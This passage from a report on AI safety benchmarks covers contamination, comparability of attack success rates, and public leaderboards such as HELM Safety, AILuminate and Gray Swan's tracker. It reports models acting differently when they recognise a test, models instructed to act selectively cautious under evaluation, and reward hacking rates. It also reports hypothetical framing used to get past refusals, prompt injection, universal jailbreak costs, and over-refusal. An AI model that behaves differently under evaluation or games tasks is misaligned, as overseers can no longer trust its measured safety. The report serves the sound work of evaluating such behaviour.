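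The better-supported finding is that models fail in different ways. Grok 4.1 Fast had a severity score of 0.87 for help with attacking other AI models and 0.35 for copyright, while GLM-5.1 had 0.91 for financial scams and 0.47 for dehumanising text. A single harmful-response rate would hide these differences.

### Coverage of the 210 reviewed benchmarks

Yu and colleagues studied what safety benchmarks leave out. They sorted the 210 benchmarks by how well researchers already understood the risks being tested:

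- 170 test known risks with prepared prompts or triggers
- 33 search for new forms of known risks, for example by generating attacks automatically
- 5 test problems that other parts of machine learning have documented but safety researchers rarely test, such as failures on unfamiliar data
- 2 look for risks that nobody had foreseen

Only 72 of the benchmarks document their blind spots. Almost all (198) acknowledge uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer rather than with a measurement.

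Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations. On coverage, they recommend stating which risks the benchmark omits, searching for new risks, and treating known machine-learning problems as safety problems. On measuring risk, they recommend calling a result an observed frequency rather than a probability and relating it to real use, justifying any levels of severity, and quantifying uncertainty. They also recommend defining harm and saying whose values the definition reflects, recording exact versions and settings, drawing on real conversations, and revising the benchmark with help from the people it affects.

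Yu and colleagues also suggest adding a safety margin when using a benchmark result to estimate real-world risk, as engineers do when they design a bridge to carry more than its expected load. Engineers can test materials until they break, but nobody knows how much a harmful-response rate understates the harm in everyday use. Yu and colleagues suggest basing the margin on expert opinion or the level of risk that a field tolerates, so two evaluators could easily choose different margins.

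Some of the advice conflicts, because a benchmark that changes often stays relevant but its new scores can't be compared with its old ones. Developers can manage this by numbering each version and keeping the old ones available. Of the 210 benchmarks, 186 use fixed data, which makes scores easier to compare over time but leaves more time for the prompts to end up in training data.

### Contamination

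Direct evidence that training on test questions raises scores comes from capability benchmarks. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared copies of a small Qwen model trained with and without the questions from six science and mathematics tests. The copy trained on the questions averaged 53.3%, while a copy trained on a similar amount of clean data averaged 42.5%.

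Safety benchmarks may be easier to contaminate because the correct response to every prompt on a list of harmful requests is a refusal. The model only needs to recognise the prompt, not remember a separate answer for each one.

Evidence on safety prompts is less direct. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten classifiers that companies use to filter prompts and replies. It reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts from outside public benchmarks, and suggests contamination as a possible cause. But the new prompts may have been harder, and the classifiers are not chat models. Galisai and colleagues tested chat models, but their result is similarly ambiguous because rewording the requests may also have disguised their purpose.

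A developer can legitimately train a model to refuse requests about weapons, even if the benchmark covers weapons too. The score becomes misleading when the model has learned the benchmark's particular wording and can't apply the skill to other wording. Published checks rarely settle whether this has happened. For example, *HARC* (2026), which proposes a safety-training method, reports that one of its training sets shared topics but no exact prompts with its attack benchmarks. That check rules out copied prompts but would miss close paraphrases.

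### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that 24 of 37 open-weight models could tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. The best was only moderately accurate, with an AUROC of 0.714, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

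They also changed how the prompts presented the situation. Outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when the prompt described the request as hypothetical. On HarmBench, 21 of 140 such comparisons showed a significant change, with compliance rising by as much as 30 points. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results at the usual 5% level. But calling a harmful request hypothetical also changes its meaning, and people use this wording to get past refusals, so these changes don't prove that the models were reacting to a test.

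The direction of the effect may depend on what kind of test the model identifies. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) studied models that mention being tested in their written reasoning. Models that described a test of capability, such as following formatting rules, were more likely to comply with the request than those that described a test of safety. Recognising a test could therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is in ordinary use.

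Item response theory can catch some of this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models in a system prompt that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, either on every prompt or only on some. A model that is cautious only on some prompts refuses requests that most models answer and answers requests that most models refuse. A check for this pattern caught 90% to 97% of these runs but also flagged 10% of genuine models.

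The same check caught only 35% of the models that were cautious on every prompt, because they looked like ordinary strict models. Comparing each model with an earlier estimate of its ability caught 84% of them, but this works only if the model behaved normally when the testers made that estimate. All these models were following an instruction, and a model trained to hide its behaviour might be harder to catch.

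### When attack success rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat each published rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a researcher must specify what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack, such as the number of attempts.

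Two rates are comparable if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing and each rate is an accurate measurement of its probability. Chouldechova and colleagues call these conditions conceptual coherence and measurement validity. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it had.

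One paper compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B and reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for GCG, but the two attacks got different numbers of tries. The new attack collected 392 replies to each request, under 49 combinations of sampling settings, and counted only the reply that a scoring model rated most harmful. GCG got one reply per request. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 replies is 98%.

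Repeating a request many times can work as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a high temperature and without any attack, and at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of the same requests had reported 88% for the best of 17 attacks on this model, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point difference means little, but a new attack that relies on many attempts should at least beat plain repetition.

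The same 160 requests fail the second condition, because many of them aren't clearly harmful. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests that supposedly break OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. Judge errors can also break this condition. If a judge is 80% accurate on two models but makes different kinds of mistakes on each, the models can score 46% and 60% even though both have a true rate of 50%.

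Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what a rate measures, comparing only rates that measure the same thing, checking that the requests are harmful, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and attack. They exempt red teaming that only aims to find examples of failure, since one example shows that a failure is possible. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) follows them in separating the effects of how researchers count attempts from the effects of judge accuracy, and does so for several kinds of attack.

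### A worked example: the mix of prompts

Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests for knowledge and 55% of requests for malicious code, the two kinds that Young and Moody separate in their prompt bank. On a set that is 80% knowledge requests, its refusal rate is:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 55% = 87%

On a set that is 20% knowledge requests, it is:

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 55% = 63%

Only the mix of prompts has changed. A different mix can also reverse a ranking. A second model that refuses 80% of both kinds of prompt scores 80% on either set, so it ranks behind the first model on one set and ahead of it on the other.

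Unsafe rates also vary between categories in real benchmarks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the tested systems gave unsafe replies to 1.56% of plain requests about violent crime and 20.31% of those about sexual content. A set with four violent-crime requests for every sexual one would give an unsafe rate of 5.3%, and the reverse mix would give 16.6%.

If both studies publish a rate for each category, a reader can correct for the mix by applying the same weights to both. With equal weights, the first model in the example scores 75% and the second scores 80%.

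### A worked example: the number of attempts

Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of success on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁵ = 1 − 0.603 ≈ 40%

One study could therefore report a rate of 2% and another a rate of 40% for the same attack on the same model.

It is tempting to use this formula to convert one study's figure into the other's, but that works only if every request has the same chance of success. An average of 2% could also come from requests with very different chances:

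| How the 2% average arises | Success with one attempt | Success within 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 2% chance | 2% | 40% |
| Half have a 4% chance and half have none | 2% | 32% |
| 2% always succeed and the rest never do | 2% | 2% |

Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of this spread in their tests on Llama 2. Raising the temperature barely changed the average success rate for single replies, except at the highest settings. But it moved many requests from almost no chance of success to a small one, and the success rate over 49 attempts rose sharply. A reader needs the results of each attempt on each request to tell which row of the table applies.

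### Details to match before comparing two studies

Two studies have to agree on the details below, or report them fully enough for a reader to adjust for the difference:

| Detail | What to report | What to do if the studies differ |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt set | version, language, any prompts removed | compare only the prompts they share |
| Mix of categories | a separate rate for each category | apply the same weights to both |
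| Definition of harm | the rule for what counts as a harmful reply | relabel the saved replies under one rule |
| Model | exact version, date, access route, system prompt, filters | run one of the tests again |
| Sampling | temperature, maximum reply length, number of runs | run one of the tests again |
| Attack | method, the attacker's access, the model used to prepare it | run one of the tests again |
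| Attempts | number per request, and how they become one result | recalculate from the saved replies |
| Judge | version, instructions, error rates for each model | relabel the saved replies with one judge |
| Metric | formula, and the treatment of unclear or missing replies | recalculate from the labels |
| Precision | number of prompts, confidence interval | don't rank models on a difference that chance could explain |
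| Earlier exposure | when the prompts became public, any known overlap with training data | test both models on new prompts |

Several of these corrections need the saved replies or labels. Chouldechova and colleagues often couldn't correct published comparisons because researchers hadn't kept detailed enough records, so they had to run their own experiments. Publishing every reply isn't always safe, since some contain working instructions for causing harm. Ma and colleagues therefore released scores, scoring rules and edited examples, and withheld the dangerous outputs or limited them to verified researchers.

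## Public leaderboards that compare many models

A leaderboard sends the same prompts to many models and scores all the replies the same way, which removes most of the differences that make separate studies hard to compare. Testers still access closed and open models by different routes, handle missing results differently, and must decide how to combine several scores into one. Each of these choices can move a model several places in a ranking.

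### HELM Safety

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs HELM Safety. Kaiyom and colleagues launched it in 2024 because developers reported results on few shared tests. It tests every model on five public sets: HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, XSTest, Anthropic's red-teaming prompts, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. None is a code benchmark, though some HarmBench requests concern cybercrime.

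GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B judge every reply except BBQ's multiple-choice answers, and each reply's score is the average of their two ratings. Kaiyom and colleagues chose these judges partly because other models refused to grade some replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a usable verdict on only 73% of a set of harmful replies from DBRX Instruct, and most of its failures were refusals.

HELM's versions of the five sets differ from the originals. HELM sends HarmBench's requests directly, whereas Mazeika and colleagues combined them with attacks. It runs XSTest without a system prompt and with automated judges, while Röttger and colleagues labelled replies by hand. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* page, the original test used two system prompts and HELM uses none. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* page lists 995 prompts in HELM's version, out of the original 38,961 red-team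 attacks. HELM scores can therefore be compared with each other, but not with the scores in the benchmarks' own papers.

The overall score is the average of the five results, each on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is safest. SimpleSafetyTests, with 100 prompts, counts as much as all of BBQ. The average also rewards refusal. A model that refused every message would get about 1 on each of the three sets of harmful requests, 0.44 on XSTest (where 200 of 450 questions are unsafe) and 0 on BBQ, for an average of 0.69. Mistral Large scored lower than that in May 2026, with 0.67, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

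### AILuminate

MLCommons, a nonprofit whose board includes members from universities and from small and large companies, develops AILuminate with another nonprofit, the AI Verify Foundation. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0. Its many contributors include staff of NVIDIA, Google and Meta, which also build models.

The prompts cover 12 categories of hazard:

- violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
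- indiscriminate weapons, and suicide and self-harm
- intellectual property, privacy and defamation
- hate, sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, money, health or law

No category is specifically about code. Each test consists of a single message and a single reply. Version 1.0 supports only American English, with French, Chinese and Hindi planned.

MLCommons publishes a set of practice prompts and keeps the official test prompts hidden. Several language models, fine-tuned for the task, judge the replies, and people rate a small share of the replies to check the judges' accuracy. The threshold for calling a reply a violation can change with how uncertain the judges are, as measured by entropy.

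The result is a grade on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent, both overall and for each hazard. MLCommons sets the grades by comparing models with a reference system, so a better reference in a later version could lower a model's grade even if its replies stayed the same. The grades are easy for a buyer to understand, but they hide the size of the differences between models. Two models with the same grade can have violation rates further apart than two models just on either side of a boundary between grades.

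MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* reports "substantial uncertainty" in its results from the choice of prompts, the judges' errors and variation between a model's replies to the same prompt. It also notes that the prompts are artificial, not collected from malicious or vulnerable people. A few broad grades suit data this uncertain better than a ranking by scores to two decimal places. A separate MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, which reached version 1.0 in 2026, covers adversarial prompts.

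### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Two new leaderboards appeared on 1 December 2026. The first, by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, covers 56 models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) lists its five parts: versions of the public benchmarks FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, OR-Bench and Iris Safety, and the company's own AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether refusals hold up against common attack techniques. CyberSecEval includes requests for help with cyberattacks. The company plans to test malicious use of tools by agents in future versions.

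The index deliberately starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, such as those involving child safety and weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation and political preference, where the right reply is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends heavily on context. This avoids the disputes over medical and legal advice that affect SORRY-Bench and AIR-Bench, but it also makes a high score weak evidence of how a model handles the many harms that are a matter of degree.

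The score combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the share of harmless requests that the model answers, and gives more weight to refusals. The result also depends on the type of mean used. With an ordinary weighted average and a weight of 0.7 on refusals, a model that refused everything would score 70 out of 100, while a model that refused 60% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 69. A weighted harmonic mean would give the first model zero, because it falls to zero if either rate is zero.

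The index uses a harm taxonomy developed in partnership with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from 24 other organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the taxonomy is also part of Model Risk Bench, NVIDIA's free toolkit for testing models and training them to be safer.

Some of these partners have a stake in the results. NVIDIA makes the Nemotron models. Scale AI created FORTRESS and has also trained Nemotron models to be safer in four of the taxonomy's risk areas (Scale AI, *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer*, 2026). That is a reasonable way to improve a model, and it doesn't show that anyone has biased the index. But a better FORTRESS score for Nemotron would be weaker evidence of safety than a better score on a test that Scale had no part in.

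### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

The second leaderboard is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. It has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Gray Swan (2026) developed 12 of the benchmarks with NVIDIA, and those 12 cover cybersecurity, data protection, content safety, bias, and how models treat the people who use them. The company also does private evaluations for AI developers, including some whose models it ranks, but it pays for the public tests itself, controls what it publishes, and has a public policy on conflicts of interest.

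Gray Swan keeps its prompts private and reports each benchmark separately. Only some of the benchmarks concern harmful replies. Two of them measure how often jailbreak attacks get help with chemical or biological weapons, and another measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete an ordinary task. These are the results for three models from November 2026, where lower is better:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
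|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The columns for chemical and biological misuse give the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but other benchmarks on the tracker count differently. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a 2.3% success rate against Gemini 4 Argon for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. That figure is for 15 attacks, while GPT-6.2 Sol's 2.3% is for one. If each attempt against GPT-6.2 Sol had an independent 2.3% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 29% of the time. The two figures therefore describe very different levels of resistance, even apart from the difference between the attacks.

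NVIDIA took part in the work, but its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst result on prompt injection, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, another weak performer.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models for prizes. In the one held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. About three quarters of the participants never succeeded. Attempts succeeded least often against GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%).

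| Leaderboard | Who runs it | Prompts | Overall result | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Stanford University | public | plain average of five scores | a few cybercrime requests |
| AILuminate | MLCommons, a nonprofit | practice set public, test set hidden | grade relative to a reference system | no separate category |
| Safety Index | Artificial Analysis, a company | four public suites and its own | mean weighted towards refusal | CyberSecEval |
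| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Gray Swan, a company | private | separate rates | cybersecurity benchmarks |

### Refusals by a filter and by the model

A model can decline a request because its developer trained it to, or a filter that the provider runs alongside the model can block the request or the reply. If a model declines 70 of 100 harmful requests and a filter blocks 24 of the other 30, the person sending the requests sees a refusal rate of 94%. Filters also add to over-refusal. If the model declines 4 of 100 harmless requests and the filter blocks 5 of the rest, the over-refusal rate rises from 4% to 9%.

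Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, where safety classifiers may be running. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without these classifiers. Two models that are equally good at refusing could therefore score 94% and 70% only because one comes with a classifier.

The company reasons that its tests should imitate a motivated attacker, who can download an open model and run it without a filter. That makes sense for measuring how easily a criminal could get help. The index is less useful to a bank that plans to run an open model behind its own filter, since the bank's system would probably refuse more requests than the index suggests.

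Leaderboard tests can overstate how often an open model would refuse a determined attacker. The Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral release the weights of their leading models without protection against tampering. An attacker can retrain such a model until it stops refusing, as the developers of Dolphin did with an earlier open model.

A model's own refusals matter most where no provider is involved. Scale AI gives the example of a defence agency analyst who uses an open model on a network with no outside connection. The analyst first asks for a summary of public reports about a chemical plant accident, then asks how to cause one, presenting the request as a training exercise. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, similarly says that companies hosting open models themselves want to know that a model has "reasonable alignment built in".

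Filters also complicate scoring, because a blocked request may return an error message or nothing at all. The tester can count this as a refusal, a harmless reply or missing data. The choice made a large difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's result in Scam2Prompt, because the model's filter blocked many of the requests. Artificial Analysis separates refusals by the provider's service from refusals by the model, so readers can see which of the two they are relying on.

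### Do the rankings agree?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, uses four sets of public results in its Summer 2026 index: HELM Safety, AIR-Bench 2024, TrustLLM and a dashboard from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). TrustLLM combines more than 30 datasets on truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness. The CAIS dashboard averages six tests, including attacks on agents, refusal of dangerous virology questions and honesty under pressure.

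The institute collected these scores in May 2026 for the same eight models, which makes them easy to compare:

| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
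| GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Mistral Large | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Among Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini ranks last on all four leaderboards. GPT-5.5 ranks first of the three on HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, and Claude ranks first on TrustLLM and CAIS.

GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Max are harder to rank. GLM comes first on AIR-Bench but sixth on HELM Safety, although Stanford runs both. AIR-Bench contains only requests that a model should refuse, so a very strict model does well on it. HELM Safety includes XSTest, where GLM scored 0.46, close to the 0.44 that a model would get by refusing everything. Strictness doesn't explain all of GLM's results, because GLM also scored only 0.81 on the openly harmful requests in SimpleSafetyTests. Qwen has the best score on HELM Safety but comes fifth on CAIS.

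Across all eight models, the rank correlation between HELM Safety and AIR-Bench is 0.47. Without Mistral Large, which is last on every leaderboard, it falls to 0.20. TrustLLM's correlations with the other leaderboards are higher, between 0.74 and 0.77, but seven of its eight scores lie between 0.57 and 0.62, so small changes could reorder them. All these correlations are rough because they cover so few models.

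The leaderboards disagree partly because they include different tests. GPT-5.5 scored 0.99 on HELM's version of HarmBench, but its figure for virology questions on the CAIS dashboard is 84.0, compared with 42.3 for Claude. CAIS describes this figure as a refusal rate, but lower is better on the dashboard, so it must be the share of dangerous questions that the model answered. A model can refuse nearly all of a well-known list of harmful requests and still answer most of the expert questions that specialists think it should refuse.

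BBQ contains no harmful requests, but it affects HELM Safety's ranking. Mistral Large scored 0.14 on BBQ, well below the roughly 0.33 expected from random guessing on its three-option questions. Wrongly formatted answers may partly explain the low score, since HELM accepts only exact matches. Without BBQ, Mistral Large's average would rise to 0.81 and GLM 5.1 would be last, at 0.77.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's BBQ score is 0.00, which looks like a failed run. Gemini's average of 0.87 excludes this score and would be 0.70 with it. Qwen3.6 Max has no result for the attacks on agents in the CAIS dashboard, so its average there covers only the other five tests. Those attacks were a weak point for most models. If Qwen had matched the average of the other seven models on them, it would have dropped from fifth place to sixth. The institute's AIR-Bench figures also contain an unexplained error, where Gemini's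 overall score of 0.77 is lower than all four category scores it should summarise (0.81 to 0.85).

Adversarial tests can separate models that score the same on these leaderboards. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 combinations of known attack techniques against each of four models and calculated the cost of finding a "universal jailbreak", a single attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the cost as about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost above $14,200 for each. Grok and Gemini had tied on HELM Safety, but their jailbreak costs differ almost fivefold. Part of that difference may come from FAR.AI testing a newer version of Grok. Gemini also trailed the leading Anthropic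 and OpenAI models on HELM Safety, but by a much smaller margin of about 0.1.

Public scores also had a limited effect on the institute's grades. Members of a panel of seven experts graded each company on "current harms" using nine indicators with no fixed weights. Four of these were the leaderboards, and the others included privacy, military use and how companies responded to serious incidents. Google DeepMind got a C and xAI got an F, although Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 tied on three leaderboards and Grok did better on the fourth. The institute treats benchmark performance as a minimum because many real harms, such as wrongful deaths linked to chatbots, are hard to measure in a test.

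Developers use public suites less in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Stanford HAI found their reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks sparse in 2026. Meta's Muse Spark had no scores on the four leaderboards the Future of Life Institute used, so neither the institute nor other outsiders could compare the model with its competitors on the same tests.

### Public and private prompts

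Public prompts let outsiders check a benchmark. Because researchers could read and rerun them, they found that AdvBench contains repetitive prompts, that some supposedly harmful requests are harmless, and that judges give different labels to the same replies. Anyone who doubts a HELM Safety score can send the same requests to the same model.

All five of HELM Safety's test sets have been public since 2024 or earlier, so models may have been trained on them (contamination). A score of 1.00 on the 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises dangerous requests in general.

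Gray Swan keeps its prompts private to prevent this. It publishes its method and lets anyone reuse its results, but outsiders cannot check whether a reply it counts as a failure was harmful, or whether the prompts repeat each other. They have to trust the company, so its conflict-of-interest policy matters more than Stanford's would.

Private prompts don't stay completely secret, because to test a closed model, Gray Swan or MLCommons usually has to send them to a service that the model's developer controls. The developer could collect them from a single test. Leaderboards therefore need to replace private prompts regularly, which makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

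Testing with both public and hidden prompts is a good compromise. AILuminate has practice and hidden prompts, and the FORTRESS leaderboard of Knight and colleagues has more than 1,000 adversarial prompts, 500 of them public. The gap between a model's results on the two sets can reveal contamination if the sets are equally difficult. Testing a model that predates the benchmark can help check this.

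Suppose an old model gives harmful replies to 20% of the public prompts and 22% of the private ones, while a new model gives them to 3% of the public prompts and 14% of the private ones. The gap has grown from 2 points to 11, which suggests that the new model has learned some of the public prompts. In that case, 14% is the better estimate of how often it gives harmful replies. If the benchmark's owner published only the combined score, outsiders could not make this check.

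Competitions like Gray Swan's avoid the problem differently, by having people write new attacks each time. These competitions are better at finding weaknesses than at measuring progress. A break rate of 2.8% depends on who took part and which models they chose to attack, so a lower rate in the next competition could mean safer models or less skilled attackers.

Hidden prompts deserve more weight for the newest models, because their developers have had time to prepare for the public ones. The case for hidden prompts is weaker if the organisation that keeps them also sells services to the companies it ranks. An independent reviewer with access to the hidden set could check the labels without publishing the prompts.
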